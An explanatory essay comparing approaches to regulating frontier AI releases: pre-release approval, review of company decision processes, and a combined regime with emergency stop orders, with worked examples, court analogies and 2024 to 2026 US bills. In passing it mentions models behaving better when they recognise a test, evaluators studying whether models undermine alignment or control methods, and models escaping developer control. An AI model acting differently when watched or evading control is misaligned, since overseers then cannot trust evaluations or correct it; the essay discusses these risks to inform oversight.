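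For the March release, the company would first submit a file describing the model, the intended users, the safeguards and the test results. The review would have to start well before March. Drug regulators follow trials on roughly the same schedule as the drug company, so an AI regulator would probably want access during development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that companies first notify the government before large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually ask permission to train.

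Next, the regulator would check the evidence. Belfield expects government institutes and independent testers to run their own evaluations, which would require access to the model and perhaps to its weights. These tests may reveal only part of what the regulator needs to know, but they would keep it from depending entirely on the company's account.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays off the market if the company has to show that it is safe enough, but can be released if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. Supporters of approval usually put the burden on the company, which knows more about the model and can pay for more tests.

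Belfield's version, which he calls release gate regulation, would let the regulator ask for further tests, stronger safeguards or more training to change the model's behaviour. The regulator could also approve the March release for a few thousand vetted users and reconsider after six weeks. If it refused, it would give its reasons, and the company could either fix the problem and reapply, or appeal to a court.

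After approval, the company would report incidents, and the regulator could add conditions or withdraw permission if new dangers appeared. Withdrawing permission works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch off access. It does little once the company has published the weights, so a regulator would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before allowing publication.

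Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is desirable, but they doubt that AI is ready for it. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas developers and their customers keep modifying AI models, and a little extra training or a new set of tools can change what a model can do. A regulator might approve the original and never see the modified version. Regulators also need to know which harms to look for and how likely they are. Drug regulators have long measured liver damage, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes from AI. Labs could also move to countries with weaker rules.

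Some features of the industry make it easier to require approval. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and the firms that supply the computing power may notice an unreported training run. Carpenter and Ezell also note that drug approval took decades to develop. From 1906, the US government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it did not review them before sale until the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning by trial and error is a poor plan if the first serious error is a catastrophe.

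### Safety cases

Much of the company's submission could take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Belfield points out that regulators already require safety cases for building and running nuclear power plants. In a safety case, the company states its conclusion and shows which evidence supports each step, so the regulator doesn't have to work out what the test results prove.

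For the March model, the main claim might be that offering it through the company's own service will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. The company could support this by claiming that its filters stop dangerous requests, that thieves can't get the weights, and that staff will notice and respond quickly if the filters fail. It would list evidence for each claim, such as the results of a month-long test in which hired experts tried to get past the filters. It would also state its assumptions, for instance that the experts were as skilled and persistent as a real attacker.

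A reviewer can use a company's safety case to see which assumptions to question. Suppose the company uses two filters, each of which misses 5% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 0.25% of those requests get past both. If the same trick works on both filters, as many as 5% could get through, twenty times as many. A company that uses the lower figure needs evidence that the filters fail independently, and a regulator can ask for that evidence without knowing anything about the company's internal politics.

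The regulator's approval covers only the stated use. If the company later publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, and the argument no longer holds. The company would then need a new case, perhaps one showing that the model can't give much help with weapons even without safeguards. A safety case can also be well written but wrong, particularly if the company chose the evidence, so its value depends on how well the reviewer can challenge it.

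### Who has proposed it

Carpenter and Ezell trace the idea through proposals from 2023 and 2024. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. Others, including Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposed licences for developing or deploying models or for running large data centres. Libertarian organisations and writers quickly opposed the idea. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review powerful models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment.

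Some later bills would require testing without requiring a model to pass. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would forbid a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme and handed over its code, training data and weights on request. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from MIRI, a research institute that fears human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill as a foundation for stronger oversight. But even if the department reported that a model was dangerous, the bill would give it no power to stop the release. A developer that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. Over six weeks, the minimum fine would total $42 million, less than the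 $50 million that the release was worth in the earlier example.

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Congressman Josh Gottheimer replied that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In September he and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, so the agency could evaluate their use in cyberattacks and weapons.

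A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further by letting the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet agreed how much power the government should have.

Developers have also asked for rules of this general kind. In September, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants Congress to require models to undergo evaluations before deployment. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed a narrower power, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more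 than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Thresholds like these set how bad the harm must be, but a regulator would also need to know how likely it must be. At a probability of one in a million, even the $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of only $100,000.

On December 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* proposed independent testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and a ban on the most dangerous ones. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to models that a company keeps for itself. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban would not apply to internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer.

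### Legal limits in the United States

An American regulator would first need authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to strike down a climate rule, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, conclude that no existing agency can run a general approval system. LawAI, a think tank, objects that the government has meanwhile used legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. It also wants Congress to legislate.

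The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a harder problem. Mark and Scher think courts would probably not protect model weights, since people don't use billions of numbers to express ideas to one another. But courts may well protect text that people produce with a model, and a company could argue that a licence requirement is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. A licensing system for speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts don't insist on these safeguards if the rule is neutral about content and controls only when, where or how people speak.

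The last safeguard is in some tension with requiring a company to prove its model safe. The two can be combined if the company must submit a safety case to get a decision and the government must defend any refusal before a judge. The government might then struggle to defend a refusal based only on gaps in the company's evidence. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more receptive to a concrete danger, such as help with biological weapons, than to the more abstract fear of losing control of an AI system.

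Slow rulemaking is another obstacle. Before an agency can issue a major rule, the White House budget office may take 90 days to review the draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. These delays affect changes to the general rules, not decisions on each release, so a regulator could still rule on the March model quickly, though it might be using last year's tests. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure.

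### Blame for delay

Critics of approval requirements say that regulators are too cautious because people blame them more for harmful approvals than for harmful delays. If an approved model helps someone carry out an attack, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. But if the regulator holds back a model that would have sped up medical research, the patients who might have benefited never find out.

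In the version of the example with $130 million in benefits and $100 million in expected harm, the release is worth making. But a regulator that feared blame and counted harm twice would put the harm at $200 million and refuse. The public would lose $30 million in net benefits, and probably only the company would complain.

Defenders of approval can reply that the company's bias is larger. With these benefits, a release is worth making if the chance of disaster is below 0.13%. The blame-averse regulator would refuse any risk above 0.065%, half the correct level, while the company would accept any risk up to 1%, nearly eight times the correct level. But this reply depends on how timid the regulator is. A regulator that counted harm ten times over would be too strict by a larger factor than the company is too lax.

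Supporters of case-by-case review can also say that a regulator can reverse a delay but not a catastrophe. That is mostly right, although delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Better rules could reduce regulators' bias toward delay. A law could set a deadline for each decision, require the regulator to publish an estimate of the harm a delay would cause, and allow limited releases while testing continues. The First Amendment's requirement of prompt decisions would also discourage delay. Lawmakers could also require approval only for major decisions, such as releasing a much more capable model or publishing its weights, and not for small upgrades.

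### Blocking part of a bargain

The public choice argument supplies another objection: a regulator that blocks an early release may also undo the bargain that paid for safety research.

Blocking an early release can also end research that would have prevented future harm, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of waiting. In the example, waiting six weeks reduces expected harm by $50 million and costs the company $10 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If the lost research would have prevented $20 million in harm, the public is still $20 million better off. If it would have prevented $80 million, the public is $40 million worse off.

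Supporters of decision review can answer that if a company accepts a risky release in exchange for something better, such as valuable research, it can disclose the deal in its submission. The regulator can then review both together. It should be sceptical, because promising valuable research is easier than checking its value. But if the company says nothing, the regulator has little reason to assume that a risky release makes something better possible.

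Regular review would also change how factions within a company bargain. If a major release needs the regulator's approval, the factions can't treat its date as theirs to trade. The product team might agree to fund safety research only if the regulator approves the date, or the factions might bargain over something else. The safety staff would no longer have to give anything up to get the tests that the law requires. But they would also lose some leverage, since the company has less reason to make concessions for their agreement when the regulator has the final say.

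## The case for reviewing how decisions are made

By the time a company asks a regulator to approve a model's release, its staff have already decided what to train it on, which dangers to test for and which incidents to treat as minor. Supporters of process review think the regulator can do more good by checking how the company makes all its decisions than by remaking one of them. The company also knows far more about its models than the regulator does, and supporters would rather make it use that knowledge properly than ask officials to match it.

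### Making companies manage their own risks

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum make this argument about AI in general, from film recommendations to chatbots. They object to "guardrails", meaning fixed rules about how developers must build AI systems or what the systems may do. Developers use AI for too many purposes, and change it too quickly, for a regulator to write such rules in advance. Fixed rules can also be ineffective. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by using zip codes.

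Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash because it leaves room to move but needs a person holding the other end. The company would write down what its system is for and how it could fail, adopt procedures to reduce those risks, check whether the procedures work and revise them. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the plans and the data behind them. In one of their examples, a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. Its system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

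They cite studies that found less pollution and less foodborne illness after governments required this kind of planning, but add that good results are "never guaranteed". They leave open the main design questions of which systems need such rules, what exactly a company must do, and how its staff should oversee the systems. Where a type of system has caused trouble before, they would consider having the regulator approve the company's management plan.

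The variety of AI systems is a good reason not to write one detailed rule for all of them, but a weaker reason not to review individual releases, since a regulator that examines one model at a time can account for its peculiarities. The point about information is a stronger argument for process review, because an official with a few weeks to judge the March model would depend heavily on company specialists who had worked on it for months.

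### Overseeing the whole company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly discuss whom a law should cover. They argue that coverage should depend on a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, because features of models are a poor test. Bills have often used the amount of computing power spent on training a model. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold.

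They also think the rules themselves should often address a developer's procedures and activities, because some risks aren't tied to a particular model. A rival might steal the company's research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Other risks pass from one model to the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a powerful model to discover a better design, then training a new model so efficiently that it stays under the regulatory threshold. A regulator that waited for each model to cross the threshold would miss the new one, while a regulator that oversaw the company could ask who had agreed to let AI design its successor, and on what evidence.

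Tests of a finished model can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the limits of such tests. When a regulator has less reason to trust the final test, it needs to know more about how the company trained and monitored the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law should require of the companies it covers, and note that their proposal is compatible with light or strict requirements. But they say the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public understand the risks. Process review suits that aim fairly well, because the regulator keeps learning between releases.

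### A record and a name

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) makes the most specific proposal. It would have developers keep a record of every consequential decision, including the many that come before a release. Before anyone acts on a decision, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would add what happened afterwards.

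Each decision would have an owner, a senior person who could be asked later why they made it. The owner could not be a committee, because each member could blame the others. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary stating who owned the decision, whether anyone had challenged it, and what the outcome was. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it.

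After a serious failure, a public review would judge the decision by what people knew when they made it. Reviewers would check whether the decision's owner had disclosed the evidence, admitted what they were unsure of, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. An owner who had done all this could defend a decision that turned out badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that reviewing outcomes alone would reward people for avoiding hard cases, as when surgeons keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

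They also want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building keeps getting faster and checking doesn't, a company may be starting on a new model before anyone has dealt with the problems in the last one. Each company would therefore announce in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. Neither figure measures safety, since a long review can still be a poor one.

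Rosenbacke and colleagues present their proposal as a start. One company could begin publishing such records next week, but they expect lasting oversight to need a law. They leave much of that law's content for later, including what evidence would justify stopping a company. They also want a supervisor who can halt certain actions, which already goes beyond process review. They concede that the governance theories they draw on don't prove that their measures would work. Three of them develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

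### Six tests of a sound process

An inspector can't do much with an instruction to check that a company decides "soundly". These six tests, several of which follow Rosenbacke and colleagues, are more definite:

| Test | What the examiner looks for |
|---|---|
| The company fixed its criteria before it saw the results. | A dated document that says which results would count as a pass |
| The evidence reached the person who decided. | The full results, failures included, among the papers that person received |
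| Someone answered each serious objection in writing. | A reply that deals with what the objector actually said |
| The challengers gain nothing from approval. | Pay and promotion that don't depend on the launch |
| Someone could have stopped the release. | A named person with that power, and an occasion when they used or rehearsed it |
| The company explained any departure from its policy. | A signed reason, dated before the release |

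Medical researchers pass the first test when they register a trial's goals before it begins. Otherwise they could choose a goal after seeing the results, picking one that the drug happened to meet.

AI companies would find the fourth test hard to pass, because they pay many employees partly in shares. A safety researcher with $5 million in shares gains $50,000 if a launch raises the company's value by 1%. An examiner could still ask whether the researcher gets a launch bonus and who decides on her promotion. Alternatively, the company could bring in challengers who own no shares.

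For the fifth test, Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as an unproven claim if nobody has used or tested it. Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so an examiner would want to know whether the officer's objection alone is enough to hold a release.

A company with a reckless standard could still pass all six tests, but the first test at least requires the company to write that standard down before the release, when a legislature or the public can still object.

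### One release with two histories

Suppose that in January the company writes down a condition for releasing its March model. Hired experts will send 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filters must let through no more than 10. On February 10 the company learns that the filters let through 15.

The safety staff object. They want six weeks to improve the filters and have new experts attack them. The executives reply that engineers have blocked the trick behind most of the failures, and that only 6 of the same 1,000 requests got through in a retest. The staff answer that the retest proves little because the engineers had already seen those requests. The executives accept this and limit the release to 500 vetted business customers until new experts have tested the filters. The chief executive signs a note explaining why the company is going ahead before a test that its policy normally requires.

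This company does well under process review. It left its January criteria unchanged and admitted that it had not met them. The chief executive saw both results and the staff's warning about the second. The company answered the objection and changed its plan in response. The head of safety owns shares but gets no launch bonus. A senior officer could have held the release, and last autumn she delayed a smaller one. The company explained its departure from policy in time. The examiner may think it should have waited the full six weeks, but in a process review she does not overrule the release date.

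Now suppose that the examiner receives a file with exactly the same documents but finds different dates in the company's computer logs:

| Event | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| The company writes its criteria | January 12 | January 12 |
| The test results arrive | February 10 | February 10 |
| The safety staff file their objection | February 12 | February 20 |
| The executives finish their written answer | February 17 | February 20 |
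| The chief executive approves the release | February 24 | February 13 |
| The company releases the model | March 1 | March 1 |

In the second history, the chief executive approved the release on February 13, and the sales team told customers that afternoon. A week later someone noticed that the file had no objection in it and asked the safety staff to write one. The executives answered within the hour. They had always planned to start with 500 customers because they were short of computing power, but the limit appears in the file as a concession to the safety staff.

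Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about records in which the objection and the reply are both real, but the objection came too late to change anything. An examiner who only checks that the documents exist will pass the company. To catch this, she needs the original time stamps, the messages to customers and private conversations with staff. She also needs to know that nobody has edited the logs, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep its own copies and check a sample of decisions. Even these checks would not expose safety staff who had agreed to drop their objection in exchange for something else and then filed a mild one on time.

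The model is equally dangerous in both histories, since it has the same filters and the same 500 customers. The histories differ in how the company would have handled a worse result. In the second, the staff's objection would have come too late even if 500 requests had got through the filters.

A flaw like this is easier to find across many decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of releases stopped. Suppose that at a company with a sound process, one serious objection in five changes the decision. The chance that twenty separate objections would change nothing is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%, so a regulator could reasonably ask a company with that record to explain it. Once companies know that the regulator counts changes, though, they can stage them. For example, an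 executive who wants to launch on March 1 can propose February 20 and then agree to a delay when someone objects.

### How courts review process

Courts have long judged how other people make decisions. Under the business judgment rule, US courts generally won't second-guess a decision by a company's directors if they were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had failed in their duty to inform themselves before agreeing to sell the company. They had approved the sale after a meeting of about two hours and a twenty-minute talk from the chairman, without seeing a proper valuation. The court ruled against them even though the price was well above what the shares were trading for.

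That is almost purely a review of process. Afterward, boards began buying written opinions from banks that a sale price was fair, which improved their records and sometimes their decisions. In 1986 Delaware also let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for this sort of carelessness.

The rule makes sense for shareholders, who chose to invest, can spread their money across many companies, and share the profits when a risk pays off. None of this is true of someone who dies in an attack that a model made possible. The rule also treats directors who own shares as having the same interests as the people they serve. When the danger falls on outsiders, owning shares gives directors a reason to approve too much risk. Courts don't defer in the same way when a company's product injures a stranger, who can sue over a defect however carefully the board deliberated.

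Courts also review government agencies, and in the 1970s two judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how to do it. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), their court narrowly upheld limits on lead in petrol, with both judges in the majority but for different reasons. Bazelon thought that judges without scientific training should insist on procedures that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, rather than weigh technical evidence themselves. Leventhal replied that judges could not avoid the substance and had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned sensibly.

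The Supreme Court largely sided with Leventhal's approach. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power, it told judges to stop imposing procedures on agencies beyond those the law required. In *State Farm* (1983), it overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone.

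An examiner of the March release would face the same choice over the executives' claim that the second test had solved the problem. If she followed Bazelon, she would check that the safety staff had a proper chance to respond and that the chief executive read what they wrote. If she followed Leventhal, she would also ask whether resending the same 1,000 requests could show what the executives claimed. Only the second approach would catch a well-written answer that makes no sense. But that approach takes technical skill, and a regulator with enough skill to judge the answer may have enough to judge the release. That would somewhat weaken one of the main arguments for process review, that regulators know too little.

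The comparison with agencies is also imperfect. An agency must pursue a purpose set by law, publish its proposals and respond to public comments. Judges therefore usually see its opponents' best evidence as well as its own, whereas a company's file comes from its own employees. A court can also send a rule back to the agency, but a developer can't recall model weights once it has published them.

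### Who would do the examining

An examiner needs access to logs, meetings and private conversations, so she probably needs a desk inside the company. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders something close to that.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Later that month, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'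 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

The idea had a partial precedent in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let the nonprofit study their most capable internal models and assess the risk from AI agents used within the companies. METR worked in a fixed four-week window instead of waiting for a release, which suits examining a company as a whole. The companies approved what METR could disclose.

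Anthropic has mostly kept its September promise. The METR team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The company has encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

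OpenAI's pilot with the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce is narrower. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. The team will study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly disclose the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

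Safety researchers complained that OpenAI's pilot safety program fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners and thinks the pilot plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House accord, but not the September 12 pledge, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention.

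For process review, what evaluators study matters as much as what they can access. Apollo and Transluce will study OpenAI's models and tests, which helps show whether good evidence exists. Neither has described a plan to find out whether that evidence reached the executives or whether anyone answered the objections. Anthropic's evaluators are closer to reviewing the process, since Amodei assigned them to check whether the company keeps its own commitments and Accenture's team may observe how it makes decisions.

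Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Responding to Amodei's comparison with banks, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for money and can move from questions to warnings to orders, whereas an evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has neither that independence nor those powers. They suggest that developers pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own examiners directly.

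Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Governments could instead license private verifiers, an idea related to the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield (2026) proposes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*.

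### Procedures are bargains too

The most damaging objection to this position comes from *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. They argued that procedures favour whoever designs them. Congress can't watch every agency decision, but it can decide who hears about a proposal early, who may take part and who has to prove what. If it sets these rules to favour certain groups, those groups will keep winning without further help.

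Procedural rules, such as who bears the burden of proof, can greatly affect regulatory outcomes. American law required a drug company to prove that a new drug was safe and effective before selling it. But under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to justify restricting a chemical already on the market, and it restricted only a handful over the next forty years.

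A company's factions can also push for procedures that favour them. Suppose the March company gives its safety staff 48 hours to object after test results arrive. The rule applies to everyone and looks neutral, but the staff need five days to analyse the results. In the earlier example of vote trading, an early release was worth +5 to the product team and −3 to the safety staff. If the 48-hour rule leads to four early releases a year, it is worth +20 to the product team and −12 to the safety staff. The product team would therefore concede far more to get the rule than to get any single release. A regulator that reviews only procedures and ignores release dates may find that the factions' biggest bargain was over the procedures.

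In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock expected better results from general rules because people who choose a lasting rule can't be sure how it will affect them later, and so have reason to choose a fair one. A farmer who doesn't know which roads will need repair may well agree to a sensible formula for all of them. This argument works less well inside an AI company, where the product team can be fairly sure that it will want faster releases next year, and the safety staff that they will want more time.

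The same problem arises when companies design the system that will oversee them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei made his proposal while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Anthropic decided which categories of information it can remove from METR's reports, and the six companies in the White House accord are to set internal standards for their own controls. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the companies being judged must not write the rules.

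A legislature could write the rules instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes a law that would include embedded evaluators and requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. A law could give evaluators access that no company can withdraw. But McCubbins, Noll and Weingast were writing about legislatures, and AI companies have lobbyists who could influence the law. The same objection applies to approval regulation, since somebody has to choose its deadlines and burden of proof.

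The objection does most harm to the public choice argument for process review. If a release has no rationale of its own because it was one term of a bargain, the same may be true of the procedure behind it, in which case the regulator gains nothing by reviewing the procedure instead. Process review needs a different defence, and one is that companies use the same procedures repeatedly. A company decides on the March release only once, but it applies its 48-hour rule to many decisions, so an examiner can count how often each side wins under it. If the safety staff missed the deadline nine times out of ten last year, she knows to ask about that rule.

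## The case for routine process review with a power to stop a model

An examiner who finds that a 48-hour deadline repeatedly prevents safety staff from raising concerns can tell the company to change it. But if the same company is about to release a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon, process review gives her no power to stop the release. A combined approach would add that power. The regulator would routinely review developers' processes, hold them to a minimum standard of safety, and intervene in an individual decision only when a defined danger appeared.

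Supporters say this approach answers the main objection to each of the other two. Most releases would go ahead without waiting for a regulator, so timid officials would have fewer chances to hold back useful models. And a company that carefully documented its choice to take a reckless risk would still fail the minimum standard. Routine review also prepares the regulator for emergencies, because an official with days to decide whether to stop a model will do better if colleagues have been reading the company's files for years and know which of its tests to trust.

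Rare interventions would also do little to discourage bargains inside the company. In the earlier example, the product team expected to gain 4 − 5*p* by trading computing power for an early release, where *p* was the chance that the regulator would block it. If the regulator stops one major release in fifty, that gain falls only from 4 to 3.9, so the safety staff can still get their computing power.

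### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has a detailed version of this approach in the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The bill is H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and places heavier duties on richer companies:

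| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; regularly send the government a summary of risks from internal use |
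| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

A developer has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $20 billion on a model, used it only internally and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no framework, audit or verifier.

The company writes its own framework, subject to minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It must explain how it sets its risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the company followed the framework and whether the senior staff responsible for it have real authority. The auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. This is process review against a procedural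 standard, much like the yearly check Anthropic already arranges for itself.

The largest developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety practices. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The verifier can see unredacted records and talk to staff. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether those steps are enough.

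A company does not need a favourable opinion from the verifier before it releases a model. It could receive a good report in January, release a new model in March and learn the verifier's view of that model in July. The verifier must report sooner if it concludes that its earlier approval no longer holds. The company must publish a redacted copy of each regular report, which could embarrass it, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's recommendations. Later regulations might make some of them compulsory.

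The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In November, three other representatives published an outline for separate safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed.

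State law is another obstacle. Obernolte's bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, lists California's SB 53 among the laws the Act targets.

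If Congress passed the bill, the government could order a model stopped well before the routine review that is supposed to inform such orders had begun. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one, so verification might not begin for eighteen months or more. The bill sets no such delay for emergency orders.

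### How an emergency order would work

If a verifier concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

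Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against the March model on March 3, two days after its release. Normally the Secretary must first warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The company has until March 13 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has up to 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer.

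The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, until April 17. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

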